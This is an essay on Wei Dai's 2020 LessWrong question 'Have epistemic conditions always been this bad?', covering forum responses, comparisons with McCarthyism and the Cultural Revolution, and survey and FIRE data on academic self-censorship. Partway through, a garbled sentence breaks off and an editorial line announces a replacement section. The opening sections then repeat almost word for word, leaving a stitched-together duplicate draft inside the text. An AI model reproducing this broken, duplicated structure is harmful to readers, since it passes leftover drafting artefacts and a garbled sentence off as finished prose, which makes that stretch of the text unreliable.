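# Wei Dai's "Have epistemic conditions always been this bad?": the question, the answers and what they mean for AI

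## What Wei Dai asked in January 2020 and the answers he received

Wei Dai posted the question "Have epistemic conditions always been this bad?" on the internet forum LessWrong on 25 January 2020. Epistemic conditions here means how freely and how well a society or an institution lets people question claims, ask for evidence and correct errors. Over the preceding months he had grown alarmed about left-wing politics in the United States, and about what happened to open argument wherever he saw the left gaining power. He wanted to know whether this was new. Most people who answered treated the question as one about American politics and its history. Wei Dai was also thinking about existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential, and he gave advanced artificial intelligence as his example.

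Wei Dai is a computer engineer who proposed b-money, a forerunner of Bitcoin, in 1998 and has since written mostly on decision theory, philosophy and the risks of AI. *2020 Review Article*, one user's overview of a year's posts on LessWrong, describes the site's defining feature as an interest in rationality (Vaniver, 2022), and much of the discussion there concerns how to make advanced AI safe. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, a page of his brief posts, he says he has spent most of his adult life in this "bubble-within-a-bubble", where people gain status by pointing out that others have not been careful or sceptical enough. Someone used to a place that rewards doubt might find ordinary politics shocking in any decade.

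### What prompted the question

Wei Dai asked whether epistemic conditions had always been this bad or had become significantly worse in recent years, say the last five or ten. He granted that conditions in the Middle Ages were as bad or worse.

Wei Dai's first evidence came from local politics, where he had noticed an implicit norm that "asking for evidence of oppression is a form of oppression". He had seen a Facebook group write a version of it into its rules, which threatened to ban members who questioned the experiences of a marginalised group they did not belong to. By his account, when someone claims that a policy oppresses a certain group and must change, nobody outside the group may dispute the claim. A member of the group who disputes it is told that others are using them as a token, or that they have internalised their own oppression. The only response left is a rival claim on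 behalf of some other group, and the outcome then depends on which group the prevailing orthodoxy ranks as more oppressed. Wei Dai objected to the use of such a rule in policy debates. There is a decent case for it in a support group, whose members may be tired of proving to strangers what happened to them.

He also wrote that even left-wing university professors were regularly losing their jobs or being silenced for speaking against an ever-shifting "party line". He put the phrase in quotation marks because no party set the line, which seemed to come from the bottom up. He found this scarier than orders from above, since nobody is in a position to call it off. He compared it to the Cultural Revolution, Mao's campaign in China from 1966 to 1976, in which people denounced and punished one another for departing from a shifting party line. The Chinese Communist Party could end that campaign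 after Mao died. Wei Dai had himself received political indoctrination in Communist China. He did not recall reading stories like the American ones before about 2015.

The most direct prompt for Wei Dai's question was the top-recommended reader comment on a *New York Times* story about "cancel culture", in which many people publicly shame someone until they lose a job or a platform. Wei Dai remembered nothing like what the comment described from his time at the University of Washington in the late 1990s. He also reported that some of those who replied to the comment remembered things being just as bad before.

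He acknowledged that his alarm might come from confirmation bias, tribalism or a habit of catastrophising. He wrote that conditions on the right might be just as dire without his seeing them, because the left seemed to him to control the places he could observe (his local politics, academia, journalism and large corporations). It also puzzled him that he appeared to be the first person to say much about the subject on LessWrong or on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good. He suggested that perhaps others were afraid to speak and he was more "cancel-proof" than they were. That explanation calls for a little caution, because it treats silence as evidence of fear when other people might just as well have been silent because they saw no problem.

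### The consolation argument

Why would it help to learn that things had always been this bad? Wei Dai's reasoning runs as follows.

- If conditions were just as bad in the past, then society has already muddled through conditions like these.
- What society has muddled through before, it can probably muddle through again, "modulo new x-risks like AGI".
- If there is no recent trend downwards, there is less reason to expect conditions to get worse in the near future.

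If epistemic conditions had been constant, there would be less cause for alarm, though perhaps still some. Wei Dai was asking whether they had been constant, not asserting it.

Very large numbers of people suffered in the past that "muddled through" describes, and Wei Dai himself added later in the discussion that the muddling might do enormous harm to people. But the exception for AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do more or less any intellectual work a person can) is the more important qualification. Muddling through means making mistakes, noticing them late, and repairing what one can, which works when the mistakes leave somebody alive to do the repairs. A society that suppresses criticism of its farming policy may change the policy after a famine, but it may get no second attempt if it suppresses criticism of a plan to build an uncontrollable AI. No earlier period shows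 how societies with poor epistemic conditions cope with that kind of problem.

So if everyone had told Wei Dai that conditions were always this bad, he would have had a reason to relax about familiar troubles but very little reason to relax about AI. Humanity may never yet have argued openly and well enough to solve a problem it has to get right the first time. How much this matters depends on whether AI safety needs much from public argument at all, which the consolation argument leaves open.

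Wei Dai invited other reasons for calm but answered one in advance, the objection that alarm is pointless when so little can be done. He replied that alarm motivates people to find out what is going on, which is useful even to someone who cannot change the trend. This knowledge would guide his own conduct, because if a literal Cultural Revolution lay ahead, he already needed to be very careful about what he said. It would also inform strategy on existential risk and help the LessWrong and effective altruism communities defend themselves against attack from outside or the same dynamics growing within.

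### The case that conditions had worsened

By mid-2025 the question had 210 points (LessWrong's tally of readers' votes), 106 comments and one review. Vaniver described the responses as mixed, with a bit more weight behind "no, it's worse now". The review was part of an annual exercise in which LessWrong users look back at older posts. According to *Voting Results for the 2020 Review*, users nominated 400 posts, and the 121 with at least one review went on to the final vote. The reviewer called the question important but was unsure what effect it had had. The reviewer was also struck by the timing, because the first LessWrong post on the coronavirus appeared three days after Wei Dai's question, and thought the pandemic had then made the degraded conditions visible.

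These answers don't settle much about the United States, because the people who gave them were volunteers on one website and most of them argued from memory. The reasons they gave matter more than how many people answered.

One commenter copied in an email that the conservative writer Rod Dreher had published, from a Soviet-born scholar who taught at an American public university. In the Soviet Union of the 1970s and 1980s, the scholar wrote, people repeated the slogans to advance their careers, get food packages or protect their children, but nobody believed them. Academics took pride in slipping real analysis in behind the required phrases, and when the regime weakened, there were no believers left to save it. The young American academics whom the scholar was now mentoring did believe the doctrine, and two of them had cried when the scholar gently mocked some of it. On this account, the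 United States is at the start of the process, and relief will not come until the generation of the believers' grandchildren.

The anecdote illustrates a serious argument about stability. The economist Timur Kuran calls it preference falsification when people publicly state preferences they don't hold because of social pressure. An orthodoxy that rests on it can collapse quickly once people discover that their neighbours were pretending too, but one that rests on sincere belief lacks this weakness. The evidence here is one person's impression of a small group of colleagues, and in the same email the scholar reported that academics over forty often parrot the phrases to survive. That is preference falsification, and it ought to make the American orthodoxy more brittle than the scholar feared. The comparison also leaves out what the Soviet state did to people who dissented openly.

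Another commenter wrote that the penalty for saying the wrong thing had changed. In the Soviet Union, local party leaders would pressure the person's employer. Now an online mob does it, with no party behind it, and business leaders go along. Such affairs also used to stay local, so a person who lost a job in one town could look for work in the next, but now the accusation turns up wherever the person applies. The commenter, who claimed to share Noam Chomsky's politics, felt safe discussing certain data only in alt-right forums and wanted laws to stop employers from punishing people for what they say outside work.

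This seems to me-too memory what the email is not: it names something that really did change in the decade Wei Dai asked about.

The draft above broke off in a garbled sentence. The complete section below replaces it.

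## What Wei Dai asked in January 2020 and the answers he received

Wei Dai posted the question "Have epistemic conditions always been this bad?" on the internet forum LessWrong on 25 January 2020. Here, "epistemic conditions" means how freely and how well a society or an institution lets people question claims, ask for evidence and correct errors. Over the preceding months, he had grown alarmed about left-wing politics in the United States and about what he saw happening to open argument wherever the left gained power. He wanted to know whether this was new. Most people who answered treated the question as one about American politics and its history. Wei Dai was also thinking about existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential, and gave advanced artificial intelligence as his example.

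Wei Dai is a computer engineer who proposed b-money, a forerunner of Bitcoin, in 1998 and has since written mostly about decision theory, philosophy and the risks of AI. *2020 Review Article* (Vaniver, 2022), one user's overview of a year's posts on LessWrong, describes an interest in rationality as the site's defining feature. Much of the discussion there concerns how to make advanced AI safe. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, a page of his brief posts, Wei Dai says he has spent most of his adult life in this "bubble-within-a-bubble", where people gain status by pointing out that others have not been careful or sceptical enough. Someone used to such a community might be shocked by ordinary politics in any decade.

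### What prompted the question

Wei Dai asked whether epistemic conditions had always been this bad or had become significantly worse in recent years, suggesting the last five or ten. He granted that they were at least as bad in the Middle Ages.

His first evidence came from local politics, where he had noticed an implicit norm that "asking for evidence of oppression is a form of oppression". He had seen a Facebook group write a version of this norm into its rules, threatening to ban members who questioned the experiences of a marginalised group they did not belong to. By his account, someone claims that a policy oppresses a certain group and must change, and nobody outside the group may dispute the claim. A member of the group who disputes it is told that others are using them as a token, or that they have internalised their own oppression. The only response left is a rival claim on behalf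 of another group, and the outcome then depends on which group is considered more oppressed under the prevailing orthodoxy. Wei Dai objected to the use of such a rule in arguments over policy. There is a decent case for it in a support group, whose members may be tired of proving to strangers what happened to them.

Wei Dai also wrote that even left-wing professors were regularly losing their jobs or being silenced for speaking against an ever-shifting "party line". He put the phrase in quotation marks because no party set the line, which seemed to come from the bottom up. He found this scarier than orders from above, because nobody can call it off. He compared it to the Cultural Revolution, Mao's campaign in China from 1966 to 1976, in which people denounced and punished one another for departing from a shifting party line. The Chinese Communist Party, however, could end that campaign after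 Mao died. Wei Dai had himself received political indoctrination in Communist China. He did not recall reading stories like these from America before about 2015.

The most direct prompt for Wei Dai's question was the most recommended reader comment on a *New York Times* story about "cancel culture", the practice in which many people publicly shame someone until that person loses a job or a platform. Wei Dai remembered nothing of the kind from his time at the University of Washington in the late 1990s, but he reported that some people who replied to the comment remembered things being just as bad before.

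Wei Dai acknowledged that his alarm might come from confirmation bias, tribalism or a habit of catastrophising. He wrote that conditions on the right might be just as dire without his seeing them, because the left seemed to him to control the places he could observe (his local politics, academia, journalism and large corporations). He was also puzzled that he appeared to be the first person to say much about the subject on LessWrong or on the EA Forum, the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good. Perhaps, he suggested, others were afraid to speak and he was more "cancel-proof". Readers should be a little wary of that explanation, since others may have kept quiet simply because they saw no problem.

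### The consolation argument

Why would it help to learn that things had always been this bad? Wei Dai's reasoning runs as follows.

- If conditions were just as bad in the past, then society has already muddled through conditions like these.
- What society has muddled through before, it can probably muddle through again, "modulo new x-risks like AGI".
- If there is no recent trend downwards, there is less reason to expect conditions to get worse in the near future.

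Wei Dai asked whether epistemic conditions had always been this bad. He did not claim that they had, only that there would be less cause for alarm if so.

Very large numbers of people suffered in the past that "muddled through" describes, and Wei Dai himself added later in the discussion that the muddling might do enormous harm to people. The exception for AGI is the more important qualification. AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can. Muddling through means making mistakes, noticing them late and repairing what one can, which works when someone is left to make the repairs. If a society suppresses criticism of its farming policy, it may have a famine and then change the policy. It may get no second attempt after suppressing criticism of a plan to build an uncontrollable AI, and there is no historical record of how societies with poor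 epistemic conditions cope with that kind of problem.

If everyone had told Wei Dai that conditions were always this bad, he would have had a reason to worry less about familiar troubles, but very little reason to worry less about AI. Humanity has to get AI right the first time, and its public arguments may never have been open and good enough for a problem like that. How much this matters depends on whether AI safety needs much from public argument at all, which this reassurance leaves open.

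Wei Dai invited other reasons for calm, but he answered in advance the objection that alarm is pointless when nobody can do much about its cause. He replied that alarm motivates people to find out what is going on, which is useful even to someone who cannot change the trend. If a literal Cultural Revolution lay ahead, for example, he needed to be very careful about what he said today. Finding out would also inform strategy on existential risk and help the LessWrong and effective altruism communities defend themselves against outside attack or the same dynamics developing within them.

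### The case that conditions had worsened

By mid-2025 the question had 210 points from readers' votes, 106 comments and one review. Vaniver described the responses as mixed, slightly favouring "no, it's worse now". The review was part of an annual exercise in which LessWrong users look back at older posts. According to *Voting Results for the 2020 Review*, users nominated 400 posts, and the 121 with at least one review went on to the final vote. The reviewer called the question important but was unsure what effect it had had. The reviewer was struck that the first LessWrong post on the coronavirus appeared three days after Wei Dai's question, and thought the pandemic had then exposed the degraded conditions.

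These answers don't settle much about the United States, because they came from volunteers on one website, most of whom argued from memory. The reasons they gave are more useful than a count of how many people answered.

One commenter shared an email, previously published by the conservative writer Rod Dreher, from a Soviet-born scholar who taught at an American public university. In the Soviet Union of the 1970s and 1980s, the scholar wrote, people repeated the slogans to advance their careers, get food packages or protect their children, but nobody sincerely believed them. Academics took pride in slipping real analysis in behind the required phrases. When the regime weakened, the scholar said, no believers were left to save it. The young American academics the scholar was now mentoring were sincere believers, and two of them had cried when the scholar gently mocked some of the doctrine.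 On this account, the United States is at the start of the process, and relief will not come until the time of the believers' grandchildren.

The anecdote contains a serious argument about stability. The economist Timur Kuran uses the term preference falsification for misstating one's private preferences in public because of social pressure. An orthodoxy that rests on it can collapse quickly once people discover that their neighbours were pretending too, while one that rests on sincere belief doesn't have this weakness. Still, this is one person's impression of a small group of colleagues, and the scholar also reported that older academics might parrot the phrases to survive. Such preference falsification should make the American orthodoxy less stable than the scholar feared. The comparison also leaves out what the Soviet state did to people who dissented openly.

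Another commenter argued that the way people are punished for what they say had changed. In the Soviet Union, the commenter wrote, local party leaders would pressure the employer of anyone who said the wrong thing. Now an online mob does this without a party behind it, and business leaders go along. These incidents used to stay local, but now they can affect every later job application. The commenter, who claimed to share Noam Chomsky's politics, felt safe discussing certain data only in alt-right forums and wanted laws to stop employers from punishing people for what they say outside work.

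This is a better argument than the email, because accusations do travel farther and last longer than they used to. But every faction can use the tools. A commenter hostile to the left thought that the left had silenced dissent for at least a century, and that only the number of people able to publish a smear was new.

In a later exchange on the EA Forum, a commenter agreed with Wei Dai that conditions had become notably worse, and recalled that the left of the 1980s had distrusted government, corporations, academia and the media. In the commenter's view, the left had since captured all four. Wei Dai asked whether liberal democracies might still do better on average than authoritarian regimes, with the United States just going through an unlucky period. He also suggested studying "internal regime changes", a term he coined for institutional changes that greatly improve or worsen the conditions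 for intellectual progress without changing the form of government. The commenter accepted both ideas and gave as an example the allegation that the US government had outsourced censorship to large technology companies.

The concept is useful because a country can keep its constitution and elections while its universities or newspapers change a great deal. But the example doesn't fit well with Wei Dai's fear in 2020 of a party line that nobody directs. If a government is directing the censorship, voters or courts can tell it to stop.

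### The case that it was always so

Several commenters thought Wei Dai had forgotten how bad the past was. They cited religions that demanded unquestioning faith, Second World War propaganda posters, and Lysenkoism, the bogus genetics that the Soviet state imposed on its biologists. One commenter saw a recurring cycle in which a movement begins by speaking truth to power, becomes powerful itself, and keeps attacking as if it were still the underdog. Things are worst during this transition, when the movement combines radical tactics with the power of an establishment. Later it usually feels secure and mellows. On this view, Wei Dai was right that things were getting worse, but he was mistaken in thinking this was unusual.

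A more specific case was Robert Moses, the official who built parks, bridges and roads across New York in the middle of the twentieth century. A commenter who had read *The Power Broker*, Robert Caro's biography, described how Moses had investigators dig up dirt on his critics, so that for decades hardly anybody spoke against him. It also helped that he built parks, because opposing parks was like opposing motherhood, even when the money would have done more good elsewhere. The commenter thought equality now had the same protection, as a good thing whose downsides people find hard to discuss. The parallel is partial, since Moses suppressed criticism only in his own field. But the commenter also drew a wider lesson, that the official story of any period leaves out what people could not say at the time, while the internet makes today's suppression easy to see. Comparing the two from memory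 will therefore make the past look better than it was.

Another commenter recalled violence around the student movements of the 1960s and 1970s, such as the Paris riots of May 1968, the Zenkyoto riots in Japan and murders inside the Black Power movement. When women called for a debate at the 1966 convention of Students for a Democratic Society, an American left-wing group, others in the hall pelted them with tomatoes. Fear of such violence may have silenced more people than fear of name-calling does. The commenter admitted having no data and added that one of the best-known campus movements of the time, at Berkeley, had fought for free speech.

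Wei Dai replied that he had not forgotten Christianity, but that one would have to go back pretty far to find it with as much influence over journalism, universities and schools as left-wing ideology had at the time. His critic mentioned Texas, where, as far as the critic knew, textbooks still presented evolution as just a theory. Wei Dai looked into it and judged the religious influence trivial compared with what he was seeing in "progressive" school districts. He feared unwanted attention, so he sent the details in a private message, and other readers could not check the comparison. This was a small example of the self-censorship he was complaining about, in which people keep their views to themselves for fear of social or professional punishment.

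### Whether the Red Scare answered a real threat

Anti-communism was the hardest precedent for Wei Dai to account for. During the Red Scares, the waves of alarm after each world war, Americans lost their jobs over their politics, and the pressure came largely from the right. One commenter thought the pressure in 2020 was much less intense than under McCarthyism and about as intense as in the Satanic Panic of the 1980s, when many Americans came to believe that secret cults were abusing children. The commenter considered the Satanic Panic the closer match because it also grew from the bottom up.

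Wei Dai replied that the blacklisting of communists had been a response to "a rather obvious real threat". He was more worried if similar dynamics could arise without such a threat, because they might then never go away, or might keep coming back for no good reason.

The commenter who had raised the Red Scares replied with the example of the screenwriter Dalton Trumbo, who was a member of the Communist Party. As the commenter understood it, however, Trumbo drew the blacklisters' attention by supporting a Hollywood strike in 1945, and the House Un-American Activities Committee, the congressional body that investigated alleged communists, summoned him in 1947 because he was already on the blacklist. The commenter agreed that communists reasoned badly about politics, but did not think this meant the blacklisters reasoned well. The commenter also argued that a tool for silencing people works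 equally well whatever they believe, so one built for communists will also work against Democrats and Republicans, and wanted as few such tools as possible.

Participants also argued about whether the Ku Klux Klan and similar groups gave the social justice movement a real threat of its own to point to. One found this far-fetched and thought the Klan's threat was insignificant compared with Soviet espionage. The same participant objected that setting up a congressional committee could not be "bad epistemics", because epistemics is about having correct beliefs. They also noted that the film studios were responsible for the blacklist and that it had no legal force.

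Wei Dai asked about the conditions under which people argue, so the objection about beliefs misses his question. A blacklist changes those conditions whatever the people who draw it up believe. The correction about the studios is right, and it makes the 1940s more like 2020, since private employers did the punishing in both cases. Wei Dai had a point about the threat, because Soviet spies did operate in the United States. But screenwriters had no state secrets to pass on, so the danger from spies did not justify a purge of the studios. The Satanic Panic is also evidence against half of his fear, since it faded even though it had no basis in fact. That does not settle whether such panics keep recurring.

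### Overblown, or never shown to exist

One commenter, who had spent longer than most in the settings Wei Dai was worried about, thought the worry was overblown. The commenter had studied at Oberlin, a famously left-wing college, had Central American communists for in-laws, lived in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with a daughter in high school there, and spent much time on left-leaning political blogs. In the commenter's experience, some people did self-righteously try to silence opposing views and had some power to do so, but in most places that power was limited and reasonable dissent was still possible. The exceptions seemed no more common than before, and the commenter's parents had stories of enforced conformity at meetings of EST, a self-improvement programme of the 1970s. The commenter also thought that when a group treats dissent as illegitimate, this is more often a symptom of the group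 being toxic than the cause.

This is testimony, like the Soviet-born scholar's, but it draws on several settings over many years. The commenter declined to argue the case in full, because that would mean choosing every word carefully to get through a "minefield". Even though the commenter doubted the problem, they expected trouble from discussing it, though perhaps from Wei Dai's sympathisers as much as from the left.

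Someone else was shocked that nearly everyone had accepted the phenomenon at face value. This commenter pointed out that the same stories would appear if partisans were simply amplifying the cases that suited their message. Another participant mentioned the "Chinese Robber Fallacy", the mistake of judging a large group by true but selected stories. Suppose that one professor in ten thousand loses a post each year over an opinion. A country with a million professors would then produce a hundred true stories a year, about two a week, and a reader who saw them all would get the impression that such firings were common. Wei Dai's memory that such stories were absent before 2015 could reflect a rise in firings or only a rise in the reporting of them.

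Amplification does not remove the problem, because people decide whether to speak based on the risk they perceive. A hundred well-publicised firings may keep many professors quiet who were never in danger. Surveys of self-censorship come closer to measuring this effect than any count of cases does.

The shocked commenter suggested first breaking the claim into questions with definite answers: whether the accounts calling for someone's cancellation really belong to leftists, what share of leftists make such calls, and how that compares with how often people on the right report such calls. Wei Dai's critic on religion had likewise urged "real empiricism" before anyone tried to address the problem. Wei Dai agreed, and said he was hoping for ideas on how people in his position, without an academic post or the chance of a research grant, could do it.

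## Whether conditions had worsened, and how the forecasts of 2020 have held up

Researchers have done some of the counting that Wei Dai and his critics asked for. Their results bear on three questions that the thread tended to treat as one: whether pressure to conform had risen, whether the rise was unusual by historical standards, and whether it would last. Someone can think that the pressure rose but that Americans had seen worse and that it would pass, which is roughly what the commenter who argued with Wei Dai at greatest length thought.

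### Surveys of self-censorship

Surveys of the general public provide the evidence that goes back furthest. Gibson and Sutherland's *Keeping Your Mouth Shut* (2023) found that the share of Americans who do not feel free to express their views tripled between the height of McCarthyism and 2020, to more than four in ten. The share in the 1950s must therefore have been around one in seven, despite the blacklists.

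Part of the rise may come from Americans becoming more educated. According to *Free speech?*, an article from Gibson's university, WashU, education was the strongest predictor of self-censorship in the study. Among people without a high school diploma, 27% held back their views, compared with 45% of those with at least some college. Far more Americans go to college now than in the 1950s, so the national rate would have risen somewhat even if the rate in each group had stayed the same. But even the least educated group in 2020 had about twice the national rate of the 1950s, so education can't explain the whole rise.

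It is less certain what the respondents meant. *Keeping Your Mouth Shut*, a post on the Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, cautions that people understand a phrase like "free to speak your mind" in different ways. A man who has stopped telling racist jokes at work and a woman who hides her views on immigration may give the same answer, though only her silence takes much away from public debate. The answers also don't show whether anyone would have punished the respondents for speaking. The timing fits Wei Dai's account only loosely, too. He dated the change to about 2015, whereas Clark, Jussim and colleagues (2023) write in *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists* that self-censorship has been rising for decades.

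Gibson and Sutherland found more self-censorship where political opponents disliked each other more, but no link between self-censorship and how many people opposed civil liberties. In *Americans Are Self-Censoring at Record Rates*, Gibson argues that people in a minority can fall silent without a repressive government, simply because social norms give them too little support. That fits Wei Dai's fear of a party line that nobody sets. But the link Gibson and Sutherland found is with mutual dislike, so it is not evidence about the left in particular.

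Survey data allow a more direct comparison with the 1950s for professors. In *Silence in the Classroom*, Honeycutt (2024) surveyed faculty for the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, and repeated a question that sociologists had asked social scientists near the end of the McCarthy era. In 2024, 35% of faculty said they had toned down something they wrote for fear of causing controversy, compared with 9% of the social scientists in the 1950s.

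Honeycutt drew up a list of 112,510 faculty at 55 colleges, mostly elite private universities and state flagships, and 6,269 of them (5.57%) answered. A survey about free speech attracts people with a grievance. It may also put off the most frightened, and one professor reported waiting two weeks to get up the courage to fill it in. If the true figure at these colleges were still 9%, professors who had toned down their writing would have had to answer at more than five times the rate of everyone else, which is possible but seems unlikely. The 1950s figure covers only social scientists, while the 2024 figure covers all undergraduate departments. Since Clark and colleagues report more censorship in the social sciences and humanities than in the natural sciences, a like-for-like comparison might show a larger rise.

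By 2024, professors were under pressure from more than one political side. Honeycutt found that 55% of conservative faculty at least occasionally hid their political views to keep their jobs, compared with 17% of liberal faculty. But the topic professors most often found hard to discuss openly was the Israeli-Palestinian conflict (70%). One professor decided not to sign a letter calling for a ceasefire for fear that somebody would publish their personal details.

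### Counting attempts to punish scholars

FIRE also keeps a database of attempts to punish scholars for speech that the US Constitution protects. FIRE (2026) counts demands for an investigation or a firing, and cases where a university acts unprompted. It leaves out harassment and death threats that come without such a demand. An attempt counts as "from the left" if it comes from the left of what the scholar said, so the label includes students' attacks on a left-wing professor from further left.

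In its report on the years 2000 to 2022, FIRE counted 1,080 attempts to sanction scholars. The annual number rose from four in 2000 to 145 in 2022. About 52% of the attempts came from the left and 41% from the right. Those by students and colleagues came mostly from the left, while those by politicians and the general public came mostly from the right.

The large rise from four to 145 calls for caution because FIRE's count for 2021 changed substantially within a year. In March 2022, FIRE's *At least 111 professors targeted for their speech in 2021* (2022) attributed more than two-thirds of that year's cases to the left. A year later, FIRE counted 213 cases for 2021 and attributed a slight majority to the right. Much of the difference came from 61 professors on a watchlist kept by Turning Point USA, a conservative group that had urged parents and students to contact the professors' universities.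 FIRE's decision to include them raised the count and shifted the majority from the left to the right.

Old cases are also harder to find than new ones, particularly if nothing came of them. This seems to have affected FIRE's totals, which are split below at the start of 2014.

| | 2000–2013 | 2014–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 203 | 877 |
| Attempts per year | about 15 | about 97 |
| Share ending in some sanction | 87% | 60% |
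| Firings and forced departures per year | about 5 | about 17 |

Perhaps universities became better at resisting. But the early record may contain mainly the cases that ended badly, because those left a trace. The Turning Point cases explain only part of the drop, since the later share would still be at most 67% without them. Firings rose about three and a half times while attempts rose nearly sevenfold. Firings are harder to miss than petitions, so the smaller figure is probably the better guide to what happened. It is still a large increase, and it began about when Wei Dai thought it did.

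Seventeen firings a year among the country's half a million full-time faculty is about one in 30,000, yet 23% of respondents in Honeycutt's survey worried about losing their jobs because somebody misunderstood them. The database misses quiet punishments, and 14% of the same respondents said they had faced discipline or threats of it over their speech. That share may not have been growing, since al-Gharbi, in *New paper explores censorship and self-censorship in science*, gives 16% for an earlier national survey. The public cases can also do lasting damage. When FIRE surveyed 209 scholars who had been the subjects of such cases between 2020 and 2024, 94% reported harm, which for many included damage to their reputations or the loss of a job.

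Clark and colleagues define scientific censorship as obstructing an idea for reasons other than low scientific quality. They argue that scientists themselves are often responsible, and that their motives are mostly self-protection, kindness towards colleagues and concern for vulnerable groups. Of 64 cases in which scholars targeted a peer's research, nearly all involved worries about harm. In surveys of American, British and Canadian academics, between 9% and 25% supported campaigns to dismiss scholars over controversial findings, compared with 43% of PhD students. The higher figure among students gives some support to the Soviet-born scholar's impression of sincere young believers.

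The paper is an essay on existing studies, and it takes its evidence of a rise from FIRE's database. Three of its authors have also written FIRE reports, so it can't serve as independent confirmation. The authors call the available explanations for the growth in censorship plausible hypotheses. Darlow and Gray objected that some suppression is necessary to prevent harm, and that a New Zealand survey the paper cites had a very low response rate. In *Reply to Darlow and Gray*, Clark, al-Gharbi and colleagues (2024) conceded the point about the survey. On harm, they answered that nobody has measured the harms and benefits of censorship. That is fair, but it means their own call for caution also rests on judgement.

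### Whether the wave was unusual

Al-Gharbi, a sociologist, has also written a history of such movements, *We Have Never Been Woke* (2024). He counts four waves of social-justice activism among educated Americans: around the 1930s, in the late 1960s and 1970s, around 1990, and after about 2010. In his account, a wave starts when universities produce more graduates than there are elite jobs, and some of those who miss out turn against the system. The first three waves faded. If he is right, Wei Dai started university during a lull between waves and mistook those conditions for the normal ones.

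The American government also has a long history of repression and falsehood. In 1918 a federal court sentenced the socialist Eugene Debs to ten years in prison for an anti-war speech. In 1964 Congress authorised force in Vietnam partly because of a naval attack that never happened. Wei Dai's main opponent in the thread brought up the 1921 Battle of Blair Mountain. Some 10,000 miners and unionists fought about 3,000 lawmen and strike-breakers, who had machine guns and aircraft, until the president called in the army. The commenter wrote that "we simply forgot" because "it is our collective nature to forget."

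A rough comparison is possible for universities. FIRE cites estimates that between 1947 and 1955 almost 1,000 faculty members came under suspicion of disloyalty, about half were sanctioned, and 100 to 150 lost their jobs. FIRE counted 156 terminations from 2014 to 2022, also nine years. American universities now employ several times as many people as they did then, so a professor was probably more likely to lose a job this way under McCarthyism. Yet more professors now say they are toning down their writing.

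The recent wave does look new in one respect. Scholars in the 1950s thought the threat to academic freedom came mainly from outside the universities, whereas since 2014 much of it has come from students and colleagues, which makes it harder for a faculty to unite against. Wei Dai made a broader argument for novelty. He wrote that no earlier fad had achieved "interlocking, mutually-reinforcing control over most of our epistemic institutions", and that left-wing ideology had already taken over all of the humanities and social sciences.

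A committee of ten scholars has now examined that narrower claim, at the request of the chancellors of Vanderbilt and Washington University in St Louis. *Report on the State of Scholarship in the Humanities* (Boghossian, Appiah and colleagues, 2026) draws on the committee's internal reports on philosophy, anthropology, sociology, history, literary studies and music studies, consultations with experts in other fields, and some data on publications, conferences and professional societies. The committee found signs in every field that political criteria were displacing scholarly ones, but the extent varied widely. In philosophy, the problem was mostly confined to one subfield. In history, politicised work existed alongside a larger body of sound scholarship. Anthropology was the worst case, with dissent on charged topics "routinely suppressed and punished".

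So Wei Dai's "all" was too strong, even in the judgement of scholars who share much of his worry. The committee admits that its examples illustrate the problem without showing how common it is, and that most of its conclusions lack the quantitative evidence a peer-reviewed study would need. One can also object to how its members were chosen. The chancellors picked the chair, Paul Boghossian, who was already well known for a book attacking relativism about knowledge, and he picked the others. A sociologist who thinks that all scholarship carries political assumptions would reject the committee's standard for judging scholarship, whatever its findings. The report also offers little help on whether things have got worse, because the committee warns against idealising the scholarship of 50 or 100 years ago.

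### A passing panic or an established church

The thread's longest exchange was about how far the movement would go and how long it would last. Wei Dai's opponent, a commenter who had raised the Red Scares, thought that such movements start, grow, peak and wither, and that they peak higher when their home institutions are more powerful and the problem behind them is more real. The commenter expected the pressure to decline, but only after rising above the level of the Satanic Panic, because universities and the internet were a stronger base and prejudice was a more realistic concern than satanic cults.

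Wei Dai asked how much worse conditions would get and compared them to religion before the separation of church and state. In this comparison, the mainstream media were the church, schools were Sunday schools, universities were seminaries, and social media were the religious police. Each kept the others in line, and he had trouble seeing what would stop this. He therefore expected the bad conditions to last for "decades if not centuries", with occasional periods as bad as the Cultural Revolution. Religion had kept its hold on people for that long without a real threat.

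The commenter agreed that the centre of power mattered most but drew the opposite conclusion. The commenter argued that a movement based in universities and online did not control the police or the army, and that the worst damage under religion and communism had required organised violence. Both had also come to power after an older order decayed, the Catholic Church after the Western Roman Empire fell and the Bolsheviks after the Romanov state weakened. The reforms that later broke up such concentrations of power were still in place, and culture now moved faster, which made even decades seem too long an estimate.

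Wei Dai replied that violence was no longer necessary because the threat of losing a career could have the same effect. He said that debatable policies in his own town were meeting no visible opposition. The commenter agreed that this was a good point, but compared the movement to an empire that conquers outwards from a core, and argued that if it faded in universities and on the internet, it would disappear from school boards and city councils too.

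The commenter proposed to tell a lasting change from a fad by asking whether the institution would still advance the movement's aims if the people in it had never heard of social justice. A court precedent or a constitutional amendment would meet this test, but a school assembly at which boys swear never to hit women would not, because it stops when the staff lose interest. The commenter had so far seen no change that met it, and added that people in the United States, unlike people in Communist China, could still find contrary information. Wei Dai accepted the difference but pointed out that constitutional protections do break down, and that a Supreme Court willing to read the words differently would be enough to cause this.

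They also disagreed about what protects an institution. The commenter thought norms of free inquiry survive only while people keep spending time and money on them, and that professors busy with grant applications had stopped doing so. Wei Dai remembered universities having strong norms and did not find it reassuring that those norms had failed.

### How the forecasts turned out

The rise came within months. FIRE counted 87 attempts to punish scholars in 2019 and 151 in 2020, and attributed the jump mainly to the reaction to George Floyd's murder that May. The count peaked in 2021, fell in 2022, and did not reach the 2021 level again before 2025. There are other signs of decline. Companies such as Meta and Walmart have cut back their diversity programmes. In *Campus Restrictions on Free Speech Hit All Time Low, According to Study*, a post on a conservative blog, LaChance (2026) reports that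 colleges have been overhauling their speech rules. FIRE's *2027 College Free Speech Rankings*, a survey of 62,997 students in the first half of 2026, found "some improvement" in the campus climate.

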